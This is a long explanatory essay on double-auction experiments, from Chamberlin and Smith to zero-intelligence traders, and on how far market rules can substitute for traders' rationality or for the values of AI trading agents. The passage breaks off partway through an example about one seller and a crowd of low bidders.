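# How far market rules can stand in for agents' values: evidence from double auctions

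## Double auctions and how their outcomes are measured

A double auction is a market in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. The New York Stock Exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the European Power Exchange all work this way, as Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) note in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, a study of trading by language models. Economists have run small double auctions in classrooms and laboratories since the 1950s, and the traders usually capture most of the possible gains even though none of them knows what the others would pay. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder reported almost the same result for programs that quoted random prices and could not trade at a loss. This raises the question of how much still depends on traders' values if a market reaches a good result whatever they want. "Values"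 here means goals and scruples, whereas a "private value" in auction theory is a sum of money. The question has become practical now that some researchers propose governing AI agents through market design.

### A market with six traders

In a simple example, three buyers and three sellers each want to trade one unit of a good. A buyer's private value is what a unit is worth to that buyer, and the values are 10, 8 and 5. A seller's private cost is what it costs that seller to supply a unit, and the costs are 2, 4 and 7. Each trader knows only their own value or cost.

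When a buyer and a seller trade, the surplus is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price does not affect the surplus, because it only moves money from one to the other. The largest surplus this market can produce is (10 + 8) − (2 + 4) = 12, which occurs when the buyers with values of 10 and 8 trade with the sellers with costs of 2 and 4, in either pairing. A further trade between the remaining two would reduce the surplus by 2, since the buyer values the unit at 5 and the seller's cost is 7. Economists call these two traders extra-marginal because they do not trade in the efficient allocation.

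The competitive equilibrium is the price and quantity at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. At any price between 5 and 7, two buyers each want a unit and two sellers will each sell one. At 4.50, three buyers would compete for two units, and at 7.50, three sellers would compete for two buyers. Anyone who could see all six numbers would find this range in seconds, but nobody in the market can see all six.

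A market institution is the set of rules that determine who may send which messages, when a trade happens, at what price, and what is enforced. In a continuous double auction, traders can submit quotes at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets or exceeds an ask. In a call auction, the exchange collects quotes and clears them together at set times. A continuous double auction has an order book, which lists the quotes still open. The highest open bid is the best bid, the lowest open ask is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread.

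Suppose the seller with a cost of 4 opens by asking 9, and the buyer with a value of 8 bids 3. The spread is 6. The seller with a cost of 2 now asks 6.50, which becomes the best ask, and the buyer with a value of 10 bids 7. That bid crosses the spread, so the two trade at 6.50, because the usual rule sets the price at the offer already in the book. The buyer gains 3.50, the seller gains 4.50, and both drop out. The buyer with a value of 8 then raises the old bid of 3 to 5.50 to stay ahead of the buyer with a value of 5, and the seller with a cost of 4, seeing no better bid, accepts. No price would suit both of the remaining traders. The total surplus is 8 + 4 = 12, and the allocation is efficient even though no trader was trying to make it so.

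Allocative efficiency is the realised surplus as a share of the largest surplus possible, so this session scores 100 per cent. A market loses efficiency when worthwhile trades don't happen. If the second pair had held out for better prices until the close, the score would have been 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent. A market also loses efficiency when an extra-marginal trader trades in place of someone who would have added more to the surplus.

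Price dispersion, unlike efficiency, measures how far trade prices stray from the equilibrium price. It equals 100 × σ₀ / P₀, where P₀ is the equilibrium price and σ₀ is the standard deviation of trade prices around P₀ rather than around their own average. If we take 6, the middle of the range, as the equilibrium price, trades at 6.50 and 5.50 give a dispersion of about 8 per cent. If the same pairs had traded at 9 and 4.50, dispersion would have been nearly 40 per cent, but efficiency would still have been 100 per cent. Low dispersion and high efficiency often occur together, but one does not prove the other.

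### From private haggling to public quotes

In 1948, the Harvard economist Edward Chamberlin published what seems to have been the first controlled market experiment, and its results did not match the predictions of competitive equilibrium theory. Chamberlin gave each student a card bearing a value or a cost, then let them walk around the room and strike the best deal they could. The profits were hypothetical. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that, across 46 such markets, the number of trades was above the competitive quantity in 42 and equal to it in the other four, and the average price was below the competitive price in 39.

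Too many trades can lower the total surplus, as the six-trader market shows. Suppose the buyer with a value of 5 trades with the seller with a cost of 2 at a price of 3.50. The buyer with a value of 10 pays 8.50 to the seller with a cost of 7, and the remaining pair trade at 6. All six traders profit, but the surplus is 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, less than the best two trades would have produced. These deals depend on the traders' ignorance of better prices. The seller who took 3.50 did not know that two other buyers would have paid far more, and the buyer who paid 8.50 did not know that another seller would have accepted less.

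Chamberlin attributed the result to the finality of deals. In the textbook account, traders can cancel a bargain and "recontract" until nobody wants to change, whereas real sales are usually final. Vernon Smith, who had taken part in the exercise as a Harvard graduate student, came to suspect the trading rules instead. *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) quotes his recollection of lying awake one night in 1955 and thinking that anyone who wanted to show that competitive equilibrium was out of reach should test it under the most favourable rules available, so that a failure would be informative. Smith therefore borrowed the double auction from the stock and commodity exchanges and repeated the market over several trading "days" with the same cards, and the competitive prediction held.

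Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, reported ten of these experiments, most of them with undergraduates in engineering, economics and business. The simplest had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The buyers' values and the sellers' costs both ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, which puts the equilibrium at a price of $2.00 and a quantity of six. Anyone could raise a hand and call out a bid or an ask to the whole room, and anyone on the other side could accept it. An accepted quote was a binding contract, after which both parties sat out the rest of the round. Smith told the buyers never to pay more than the value on their card and the sellers never to take less than the cost on theirs. He paid the participants no cash.

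| Round | Trades | Mean price | Price dispersion (%) | Extra-marginal buyers and sellers who traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 11.8 | none |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 8.1 | none |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 5.2 | none |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 5.5 | one of each |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5 | none |

By the last round a typical price was about seven cents away from equilibrium, down from about 24 cents in the first. Smith gave no efficiency figures, but some can be calculated from the records. The largest possible surplus is $7.50. In round 5 there were six trades, none involving an extra-marginal trader, so the six buyers and six sellers who should have traded all did, and efficiency was 100 per cent. In round 4 one extra-marginal buyer and one extra-marginal seller also traded. No price in the whole session fell below $1.70 or rose above $2.25, so if neither of them traded at a loss, the buyer's value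 was $1.75 and the seller's cost was $2.25. That reduces the surplus by 50 cents and leaves efficiency at 93 per cent. In the rounds with five trades, the loss depends on which buyer and seller did not trade. There was no loss if they were the two with $2.00 on their cards, who had nothing to gain at the equilibrium price.

Smith's contracts were as final as Chamberlin's, so finality cannot fully explain Chamberlin's results at Harvard. But Smith had changed two things at once. Quotes went to the whole room, whereas Chamberlin had posted only the prices of completed deals, and traders had several rounds in which to learn. Smith thought the repetition was essential, because he could imagine a real market approaching equilibrium only through such learning. The first rounds, when traders had no experience, suggest that public quotes also matter by themselves. In the nine experiments that let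 both buyers and sellers quote, the number of first-round trades was above the competitive quantity three times, equal to it three times and below it three times. Chamberlin's markets had exceeded the competitive quantity 42 times out of 46. This comparison is only suggestive, because the students and the supply and demand schedules also differed.

Two of the ten experiments went wrong, and they are probably more useful here than the other eight. In one of them, every seller had the same cost, $3.10, which was therefore also the equilibrium price. Prices settled about 20 cents above it and stayed there even after Smith cut demand. The sellers, in Smith's words, "presented a solid front". A seller gained nothing by selling at $3.10 and evidently saw no reason to do so. Smith later ran the same design for cash, apparently with an extra five cents for anyone who made a trade, and by the third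 round every trade was at exactly $3.10. The trading rules were the same in both sessions, but the traders' rewards had changed, and that was enough to move the price.

In the other experiment only sellers could quote prices, and buyers could only accept or refuse. Sellers did well early in the first round, when five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80 although the equilibrium price was $2.25. Later in that round those buyers watched others buy for $2.00. After that they refused high asks, the sellers undercut one another, and average prices stayed below equilibrium for the remaining three rounds. When Smith let buyers quote as well, prices moved back towards equilibrium at once. The experiment used a single group of students, and Smith asked for more experiments before anyone relied on the result. Smith's own later work, as Bergstrom summarises it, confirmed that the side that cannot quote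 gets the better price, but found that the difference was small and that one-sided markets were just as efficient as double auctions. The rule about who may quote therefore seems to affect how the gains from trade are divided more than their total size.

Smith concluded that even small groups tend strongly towards the competitive equilibrium, provided that someone can prevent collusion and keep all bids, offers and transactions public. But he instructed every trader to make as much profit as possible without ever taking a loss, so the experiments provide little evidence about traders who want something else.

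### What counts as a good score

An efficiency figure is hard to interpret without knowing what thoughtless trading would produce in the same market, and what people produce. In the six-trader market, efficiency is 83 per cent when everybody simply trades with somebody. In Smith's market it is zero if all 22 people trade, because the buyers' values and the sellers' costs add up to the same sum. Smith pointed out that the schedules allow this, since the buyer at $3.25 could trade with the seller at $3.25, the buyer at $3.00 with the seller at $3.00, and so on down. The students in his market reached efficiencies of at least 90 per cent by the fourth round at the latest.

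Efficiency does not measure how the traders divide the gains. If both efficient trades in the six-trader market take place at a price of 5, the buyers gain 8 and the sellers 4; at a price of 7, the buyers gain 4 and the sellers 8. Efficiency is 100 per cent in both cases, and it would still be 100 per cent if one trader took nearly everything a partner stood to gain.

The score also leaves out effects on people who are not trading. Suppose each unit sold does 5 worth of damage to a neighbour, which economists call an external cost. Two trades produce a surplus of 12 and damage of 10, a net gain of 2. A single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 would be better, with a surplus of 8, damage of 5 and a net gain of 3. Yet allocative efficiency, as experimenters measure it, is still 100 per cent for the two trades and 67 per cent for the single trade.

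In the 1962 paper, Smith avoids the term "consumer surplus" because of its overtones of welfare and writes "buyers' rent" instead. He also quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's remark that when an invisible hand has done its maximising, "we need not necessarily attach any social welfare significance to the result". Smith did think the result had some social significance, in that nothing was wasted in the mechanics of exchange, and that is a fair description of what the measure captures.

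### Unskilled, self-interested and harmful traders

A market participant, human or artificial, can be unskilled, self-interested or harmful. People who worry about participants' values tend to conflate these problems, but a rule that works well against one may do nothing about another.

An unskilled trader wants the right thing but is bad at getting it. If the buyer with a value of 10 never bids above 3, that buyer gets nothing, the buyer with a value of 5 probably gets a unit instead, and the surplus falls from 12 to 7. Rules can help such a trader a lot. Public quotes show what others are paying, and a ban on loss-making trades prevents the costliest mistakes.

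A skilled, self-interested trader may try to get a better price, usually by shading, which means bidding below one's value or asking above one's cost. If the buyer with a value of 8 refuses to go above 5.50 and the seller with a cost of 4 gives way, shading changes only how the gains are divided. If the same buyer refuses to go above 4.80, the buyer with a value of 5 can step in at 4.90, and the surplus drops to 9. The buyer who shaded then gets nothing because of competition, though shading would be safer with fewer rivals.

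With a harmful trader, the problem may be what the trader wants the unit for. Suppose the buyer with a value of 10 intends to poison someone with it. A well-functioning double auction gives this buyer priority, because it ranks buyers by how much they will pay, regardless of why. Better trading rules would only make the sale more reliable. Struski and colleagues call a language model aligned with a market institution if models trading under the institution's rules can achieve the outcomes it delivers for humans. This is a sensible test of whether a model can trade, but a model that bid expertly for the poisoner would pass it.

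## Random traders who may not trade at a loss

Smith told his traders to seek profit and not to trade at a loss. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) dropped the first instruction and kept the second. Their finding that a market of random traders can still be efficient has held up well, but their claim that prices also converge has not. Economists still disagree about whether the ban on losses is a market rule or good sense on the traders' part, and the answer affects how much credit the rules deserve for the efficiency.

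### Random shoppers

The idea that random behaviour can produce an orderly market is older than these simulations. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that demand would fall as prices rose even if consumers chose at random, provided that nobody could spend more than they had. Suppose a household has 100 to spend and puts a random share of it, anywhere from nothing to everything, into a good that costs 10 a unit. It can buy up to 10 units and buys five on average. If the price doubles to 20, it can buy at most five, and the average falls to two and a half. The household still chooses at random, but it can no longer afford the larger purchases.

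A single household that makes a fresh random choice at each price will still buy more at the higher price about one time in four, contrary to the textbook prediction. Over thousands of households, these random differences cancel out. Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational" (quoted in Tubaro, 2009, *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*).

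Any shop can enforce the limit in Becker's argument, because a shopkeeper only needs to know whether customers can pay, not what they want or why. Gode and Sunder, inspired by Becker, also called their limit a budget constraint, but it is not obvious that a shopkeeper could enforce it.

### One line of code

The experiment began as a teaching exercise. When the stock market crashed in the autumn of 1987, much of the press blamed trading by computer programs. In *The importance of structural rationality*, a 2023 chapter, Sunder recalls that he doubted this explanation and designed a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University to find out more. The students, mostly MBA students, first traded by hand in a computerised double auction with six buyers and six sellers. Each buyer had a private list of values, and each seller had a private list of costs. One seller, for example, could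 supply a first unit at a cost of $34 and a second at $46. Prices could range from $0 to $200, and the competitive equilibrium was between $82 and $86. The students knew neither the equilibrium nor each other's lists, but their prices soon settled in the low eighties.

Each student then wrote a program to trade in their place. The twelve programs had little in common with one another or with the way the students had traded by hand. Their prices started near $100, the middle of the permitted range, then moved down to the equilibrium range, but stayed more volatile than when the students traded by hand.

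The students wanted to compete against their teacher, so Sunder and Dhananjay Gode wrote a strategy too. It was one line long. Whenever a buyer had the chance to quote, it bid a random number between 0 and the value of its next unit. A seller asked a random number between the cost of its next unit and 200. Every price in the range was equally likely:

- bid = a random draw from 0 to *v*, where *v* is the buyer's value
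- ask = a random draw from *c* to 200, where *c* is the seller's cost

If a buyer's next unit is worth 120, the program may bid 3 or 119 but never 121, and if a seller's next unit costs 60, it may ask 61 or 199 but never 59. If the buyer bids 95 when the seller's ask of 80 is the best available, they trade at 80, so the buyer gains 40 and the seller gains 20. The program keeps no record of the trade, and its next quote is also random.

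Twelve copies of the program traded with the same values and costs as the students. Their efficiency was about 99 per cent, virtually the same as the students'. Gode and his co-author assumed they had made a programming mistake and spent months looking for it. They found plenty of bugs, but fixing them did not change the result.

The published study compared three kinds of trader. The one-line program became the "zero-intelligence constrained" trader, or ZI-C. A second, unconstrained program, ZI-U, drew every quote from the whole price range, whatever its value or cost. Graduate business students were the human traders. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, a review of this research. Every market had twelve traders, and there were five different schedules of supply and demand. The people traded for four minutes at a time and the programs for 30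 seconds. Each quote covered one unit, and each trade cancelled all the other open quotes.

| Traders | Prices they could quote | Efficiency | Prices within a trading period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Their own choice | Close to 99% | Settled quickly near equilibrium |
| ZI-C | Random, but never at a loss | Close to 99% | Scattered at first, closer to equilibrium by the end |
| ZI-U | Random over the whole range | No better than about 90% | No tendency towards equilibrium |

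When traders ignore their own values, a score near 90 per cent probably reflects the schedules more than the auction. Traders who will accept any price keep trading until one side runs out of units, so the final surplus is whatever remains when nearly everybody has traded. That is 83 per cent of the maximum in the six-trader market but zero in Smith's. ZI-C traders do not have this problem, because their trades never reduce the surplus.

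From these comparisons Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency "derives largely from its structure, independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning". The paper's subtitle makes a weaker claim, that the market is a "partial substitute" for individual rationality. The stronger claim spread more widely. The paper had 569 citations in one major index by April 2021, and Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, quote several prominent economists who repeated the claim that the auction's structure accounts for most of its efficiency.

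### How a ban on losses sorts the traders

The no-loss rule does not guarantee an efficient result. In Smith's market, all 22 people could have traded in pairs without anyone taking a loss and without producing any surplus. An efficient result therefore also requires that such pairings be unlikely.

With random traders, it is the width of the range from which each of them draws. Take the six-trader market again and set the highest permitted price at 12. A buyer with a value of 10 draws bids from 0 to 10, while a buyer with a value of 5 draws from 0 to 5 and so can never make a high bid. If one buyer and one seller each quote once, the chance that the bid meets or exceeds the ask is (*v* − *c*)² / 2*v*(12 − *c*), as long as *v* is greater than *c*. For the nine possible pairs this gives:

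| | Seller with cost 2 | Seller with cost 4 | Seller with cost 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with value 10 | 32% | 22.5% | 9% |
| Buyer with value 8 | 22.5% | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| Buyer with value 5 | 9% | 1.25% | 0 |

The pair with the most to gain is the most likely to trade, about 26 times as likely as the buyer at 5 and the seller at 4. This is because a high value permits more bids that are high enough to succeed, even though none of the traders has compared partners or calculated a profit.

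These traders now meet in random pairs, quote once at each meeting, trade if the quotes cross, and continue until no trade is possible without a loss. There are only two possible outcomes. If the buyers at 10 and 8 trade with the sellers at 2 and 4, the surplus is 12 and the remaining two cannot trade. Otherwise all six end up trading and the surplus is 10. The better outcome occurs about 60 per cent of the time, so average efficiency is 93 per cent. With ZI-U traders, every pair is equally likely to trade, everybody trades in the end, and efficiency is always 83 per cent. In this small market, then, the no-loss rule recovers on average more than half of the surplus that ZI-U traders lose, even without an auction. Making quotes public and giving priority to the best ones can raise efficiency further.

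Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter published a more general version of this result in 1975, 18 years before the simulations. They studied an economy in which people make random proposals but never propose anything that would leave them worse off. As Gjerstad and Shachat explain, they proved that under weak conditions such an economy reaches, in finite time, an allocation that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. The proof requires that there are no external costs. In its general form, it also lets people trade repeatedly, which the simulated traders could not do. If the buyer at 5 gets a unit ahead of the buyer at 8, resale would correct the mistake, but buyers in these laboratory markets have to keep what they buy.

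### Whether the prices converge

Gode and Sunder also reported that ZI-C prices converged towards equilibrium. Within a trading period, prices came closer to the equilibrium price as more trades took place, and the last trades were usually near it. This is true, but *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) shows that the reason is rather mechanical. In the paper's example, the keenest buyer has a value of 140 and the keenest seller a cost of 30, so these two could trade at any price in between. The last pair who can trade profitably have a value of 65 and a cost of 55. Keen traders tend to trade early and leave the market, which narrows the range of possible prices towards the equilibrium of 55 to 60. In 1,000 simulated periods, the first prices were widely scattered and the last ones much less so, although many of the last trades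 still took place in the 40s.

When the next period begins, the traders return with fresh units and the prices scatter again. People behave differently because they remember the previous period's prices. Gjerstad and Shachat measured the difference by taking the standard deviation of trade prices within each period. The median was 8.53 in 150 periods with ZI-C traders and 1.70 in five sessions with people. They also tested a program that learns a little from past quotes and trades. It estimates how likely each price is to be accepted and picks the one with the highest expected profit. Its median was 1.74.

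The human figure comes from the sixth to the fifteenth period, when the participants had already had some practice, so it overstates how well beginners do. That practice matters to the comparison because ZI-C traders would be no steadier in their hundredth period than in their first. The learning program matched experienced people even with its earliest periods included. Gjerstad and Shachat add an example set in the Minneapolis wheat market. Suppose the first buyer of the day paid $624, the next $371, another $736 and the last $514, which is close to the equilibrium price. If something similar happened every day, hardly anyone would say that the price of wheat had converged.

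Brewer and colleagues designed a market in which the mechanical squeeze could not happen. Sixteen students at the California Institute of Technology traded for two to three hours in each of three sessions. Whenever a trader used up a value or a cost, the software immediately gave the same value or cost to another trader. Supply and demand therefore stayed constant, and the market never ran out of keen traders. The students did not know about the reassignment. In simulations of the same markets, with about 1.5 million trades in each setting, ZI-C prices were as scattered at the end as at the beginning.

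The students' prices did settle. In one stretch of trading, the first 100 prices averaged 81.2 with a variance of 85.5, and the last 93 averaged 63.4 with a variance of 6.5. The predicted equilibrium was between 55 and 60, so the later average was still slightly above it. In another stretch with the same predicted equilibrium, prices levelled off at around 76. Brewer and colleagues could explain most of this gap by how often each value and cost had come back into play. An exchange where new buyers and sellers arrive all day is arguably closer to this artificial-looking design than to a classroom where everyone trades once and stops.

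Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average ZI-C price can differ significantly from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that anyone who knows the schedules can predict the error. A trade requires a bid and an ask to cross, so trades happen only at prices where the ranges of bids and asks overlap. In the lecture series *Market-Based Systems*, Cliff (2008) explains that the average is close to the equilibrium price only when this overlap is symmetrical around it.

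When one random buyer meets one random seller, and either is equally likely to have quoted first, the average trade price is halfway between the buyer's value and the seller's cost. In the six-trader market, that halfway point is 6 both for the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 and for the buyer at 8 and the seller at 4. This happens to be the middle of the equilibrium range. Suppose instead that there are three sellers, each with a cost of 4, and only two buyers, with values of 10 and 8. The sellers compete for buyers, so the equilibrium price is 4, but the halfway points are 7 and 6. Having three asks to choose from would lower the average somewhat, but it could not reach 4, because the programs never ask less than 4 and nothing leads them to ask exactly 4. Smith's paid participants did reach the equilibrium price in a market where every seller had the same cost.

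Cliff and Bruten proposed a slightly cleverer program called "zero-intelligence plus", or ZIP. Each ZIP trader adjusts its profit margin after seeing the latest quote and whether anyone accepted it. This small amount of learning brought the markets significantly closer to the human results. So a double auction can be highly efficient with traders who learn nothing, but a stable price at the right level seems to require some learning. This limit on the original claim matters because people outside the market also use its prices, for example to decide whether to build another factory.

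### A buyer with a value of 10 and 50 in cash

The larger dispute is about the no-loss rule. Gode and Sunder treated it as discipline that the market imposes on traders. Their software blocked any ZI-C quote that could lead to a loss, on the grounds that a trader who made a loss would be unable to settle the account. On this reading, the market accounts for almost all of the result, since the traders contribute only random numbers.

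Suppose two buyers each have 50 in an account with the exchange, and each bids 30 for a unit. One values the unit at 10 and the other values it at 40. The exchange can see that both have enough money, so it accepts both bids. It sees the same bid and the same balance from each buyer, so it cannot refuse the bid that would bring a loss without also refusing the one that would bring a profit.

Gjerstad and Shachat put the same point in symbols. If *b* is the bid, *M* the buyer's money and *v* the buyer's value, an exchange has good reason to insist that *b* ≤ *M*, because otherwise it might not get paid. The no-loss rule requires *b* ≤ *v*. The first limit guarantees the second only if *M* ≤ *v*, meaning that nobody comes to the market with more money than the good is worth to them. A random bidder limited only by the 50 in the account would bid above 10 four times out of five.

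To ensure that buyers had no more money than the goods were worth to them, an exchange would have to ask buyers their values, search them for extra money and confiscate it. Buyers could still lie about their values. Even an accurate budget limit would not prevent losses when a buyer wants several units. If three units are worth 10, 8 and 5 to a buyer, a budget equal to their total value would allow a bid of 23 for the first. The simulations prevented losses by checking each bid against the value of that unit, which was possible because the experimenters had set the values themselves.

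Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the no-loss rule is really "individual rationality", the game theorist's term for never agreeing to something that leaves one worse off. Their main point, that the restriction describes the traders, is hard to dispute. They also say the comparison between ZI-C and ZI-U shows that individual rationality is both necessary and sufficient for an efficient allocation, which is slightly too strong. An allocation can be efficient even if a trader makes a loss. If the buyer who values the unit at 10 pays 30 to the seller with a cost of 2, the buyer loses 20 and the seller gains 28, so the surplus is 8, the same as at a price between 2 and 10. Individual rationality is also not quite sufficient without resale, as the random meetings that ended with a surplus of 10 show.

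Tubaro agrees that the no-loss rule isn't a budget constraint but thinks that Gjerstad and Shachat build too much rationality into it. They derive each trader's values from a model in which the trader maximises utility, and so assume the maximising that random traders were supposed to do without. Tubaro instead draws on Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote about the value of public works in the 1840s. Dupuit's consumers never pay more for something than they think it is worth, but they don't necessarily look for the best possible deal. A person who would pay up to 50 francs for drinking water will accept a price of 49, even if the water costs much less to supply. ZI-C traders likewise improve their position without trying to make the improvement as large as possible.

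Avoiding losses is a modest standard, but meeting it takes some intelligence. A buyer has to know what a unit is worth to them, which depends on their income, their needs and the price of alternatives. In an example from the economist Alfred Marshall, what someone will pay for tea depends partly on the price of coffee. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides in advance what a unit is worth to each trader and tells them.

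Tubaro also draws attention to a less visible assumption. The simulated traders had to buy their most valuable unit first and sell their cheapest unit first. This is sensible behavior, but the rules of a double auction don't require it. Dupuit's water customer does it by choice, meeting the most urgent needs first, then cleaning the house, and running the garden fountain last. This assumption probably matters less than the no-loss rule, since Gode and Sunder report similar results for a version in which each trader had only one unit.

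Sunder's chapter, written three decades after the original study, concedes that the no-loss conditions are a form of individual rationality, though one "so weak as to be almost indistinguishable from the budget or settlement constraints" that markets impose. It later acknowledges that the analysis assumes traders who "have the judgment to avoid losses", and that the freedom to refuse an offer doesn't help buyers who don't know they should refuse to pay more than a good is worth to them.

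The more money a trader has in reserve, the more the settlement rule differs from the no-loss rule. In a laboratory, a buyer's value is what the experimenter will pay for the unit afterwards. A buyer who starts with nothing and pays 12 for a unit that the experimenter redeems for 10 is 2 short and cannot settle, so the two rules are the same for this buyer. A buyer who starts with 50 can make the same mistake 25 times before the money runs out. Tubaro describes a 1987 auction study in which John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin allowed people to bid above their values. They gave each participant starting capital, added gains and subtracted losses, and excluded anyone whose balance fell to zero.

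A settlement rule therefore eventually removes loss-making traders without anyone knowing their values, but it works slowly, especially on those with the most money. The two constraints are easy to tell apart when a buyer is rich and careless. The simulations show that an efficient market doesn't need traders who maximise profit, but they don't show that it can do without traders who know what they want and stop when the price is too high.

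### Markets in which only some traders are irrational

Real markets contain both careful and careless traders. In the six-trader market with random meetings, the efficiency lost to carelessness depends heavily on who is careless. Suppose all the traders follow the no-loss rule except the buyer with a value of 10, who has plenty of cash and bids anything from 0 to 12. Average efficiency falls only from 93 per cent to a little under 93. This buyer should get a unit anyway, so the overbidding mostly costs the buyer money and does little harm to the allocation.

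Now suppose that the careless trader is the buyer with a value of 5. This buyer should not get a unit, but will sooner or later outbid someone or buy from the seller with a cost of 7, at a loss of at least 2. All six traders then always trade, and efficiency falls to 83 per cent, the same as if nobody had followed the rule. The damage therefore depends less on the proportion of irrational traders than on whether their mistakes cause trades that should not happen. A larger market would reduce the effect of any one trader, but not of a whole group who overvalue the same thing.

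List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tested the rationality of 277 children and teenagers at a shopping mall in the southern United States. Some had come to trade sports cards. Each participant chose one bundle of juice boxes and bags of chips from each of 11 sheets, and then received one of the chosen bundles. The researchers looked for choices that no stable set of preferences could explain. For example, a child might choose bundle A over bundle B on one sheet, but choose B on another sheet that offers a bundle with more of both goods than A.

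Seven months later, 104 of the participants came back for a second test with gum and candy bars. In 55 per cent of all the tests, the participant made at least one inconsistent choice. Among card traders, 66 per cent were fully consistent, compared with 34 per cent of non-traders. Children may become more consistent by trading, or consistent children may be more likely to trade. To find out, the researchers had given some of the non-traders, depending on the hour at which they visited, about $25 worth of cards to keep or trade. At the second test, those who had gone on to trade averaged 2.85 inconsistencies, and those who had received no cards and stayed out of the market averaged 3.78. This difference could easily be due to chance, although List and Millimet report that the evidence for learning is stronger once they follow the same children over time and control for other factors.

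The researchers then set up markets in which every buyer was a child who had failed the consistency test. Within a few rounds the markets were efficient and prices matched the predictions of standard theory, although sellers took a larger share of the gains than they did when the buyers were experienced. The traders bargained directly with each other, so the result does not depend on the features of a double auction.

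This is good evidence that a market can work well when buyers make inconsistent choices about snacks, but weaker evidence about the no-loss rule. A child who chooses inconsistently between bundles of juice and chips can still know not to pay $6 for something worth $5. Not trading at a loss is a much simpler test than the one the children failed, and it matters most because the random traders in the simulations fail at almost everything else. Testing what happens when people fail it too would require markets in which some buyers don't know their values or don't care about them, and the ZI-U simulations are still the closest thing to that.

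### Setting limits for an agent that spends someone else's money

A trader in a double auction therefore needs to do only three things. It has to have a figure for what a unit is worth to it or costs it to supply, refuse to buy above that figure or sell below it, and honour its own quotes when others accept them. An exchange can enforce only the last of these without help, because it can see the quotes and hold the money.

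When people trade for themselves, only they can say what a good is worth to them, but they have a strong reason not to trade at a loss because the loss would be theirs. When an AI agent buys on someone's behalf, the owner bears the loss, so running out of money does not discipline the agent as it would a person. However, the owner can limit the agent's money to what the good is worth, which Gjerstad and Shachat rightly considered absurd for an exchange to do. If the owner has 50 and values a unit at 10, the owner can put 10 in the agent's account and keep the other 40 elsewhere. The exchange's ordinary check on funds then enforces the no-loss rule exactly, even if the agent bids at random.

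Limiting an agent's funds to what its purchases are worth prevents a loss only when it buys a single unit. An agent with 23 to spend on three units worth 10, 8 and 5 could spend all 23 on the first. The owner would need to set a separate limit for each unit and have software outside the agent's control reject any bid above it. An agent that sells needs a minimum price, which a limit on its funds can't enforce. An exchange could run these checks if owners registered their limits with it, but it would still rely on the owners for the figures.

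The owner also has to keep the figures up to date. If coffee becomes cheaper, tea may be worth less to the owner, and a limit of 10 would then allow a purchase at a loss. Letting the agent revise its own limits would solve this problem, but then nobody outside the agent would enforce the rule, and the owner would again depend on the agent's judgement about what the owner wants.

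## How the matching rules select who trades

The no-loss rule stops the worst trades, but it does not determine which buyer gets a scarce unit. In the six-trader market (values 10, 8 and 5; costs 2, 4 and 7), all three buyers could profitably buy from the seller with cost 2. If the exchange chose among them at random, it would pick the buyer with value 5 one time in three. If each buyer instead bids a random amount between zero and their own value, and the exchange picks the highest bid, the buyer with value 10 wins about 55 per cent of the time, the buyer with value 8 about 35 per cent, and the buyer with value 5 only about 10 per cent. The buyer with value 5 can win only when both of the others bid below 5. Similarly, if each seller asks a random amount between their own cost and a price cap of 12, the seller with cost 7 makes the lowest ask only about 10 per cent of the time.

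When these traders met in random pairs, they reached the best outcome about 60 per cent of the time. In a second version, all six quoted at once and the exchange compared only the highest bid with the lowest ask, repeating with fresh quotes until no profitable trade remained. The traders then reached the best outcome about 78 per cent of the time, and average efficiency rose from 93 to 96 per cent. They were just as random as before, so the whole gain came from the matching rule.

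### Three ways to lose surplus

Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?*, looked for the rules behind this effect. They trace lost surplus to three causes:

- traders make trades at a loss
- traders fail to make trades that would have been profitable
- extra-marginal traders displace traders who would have added more to the surplus

The no-loss rule deals with the first cause, and giving traders enough chances to quote deals with the second. Displacement is harder to prevent because both sides of each trade profit. If the buyer at 5 takes the unit that costs 2 and the buyer at 10 takes the unit that costs 4, the surplus is 3 + 6 = 9 instead of 12. The lost 3 is the difference in value between the buyer at 5 and the buyer at 8 who was displaced. If the buyer at 8 then buys from the seller at 7, the surplus rises by 1 to 10. An extra-marginal seller can therefore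 recover some of the surplus lost to an extra-marginal buyer.

With unlimited resale and enough time, these markets would always reach full efficiency. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, rule out resale because people often cannot resell what they buy, as with services and perishable goods, and because unlimited resale would hide any difference in efficiency between sets of rules.

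### One seller and a crowd of low bidders

A simple example shows how bad displacement can get. A seller with a cost of 0 has one unit to sell. One buyer values it at 1, and an unlimited number of other buyers all value it at the same *v*, somewhere between 0 and 1. The surplus is 1 if the first buyer gets the unit and *v* if one of the others does. In each round, everyone quotes at random under the no-loss rule. If the highest bid is at least as high as the ask, that bidder trades with the seller. Otherwise, everyone draws a new quote.

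In a crowd this large, somebody always bids almost exactly *v*. The buyer at 1 therefore has the highest bid only when that buyer bids more than *v*. Each round can end in three ways:

- The buyer at 1 bids more than *v*, and the seller asks no more than that bid. The probability is (1 − *v*²)/2.
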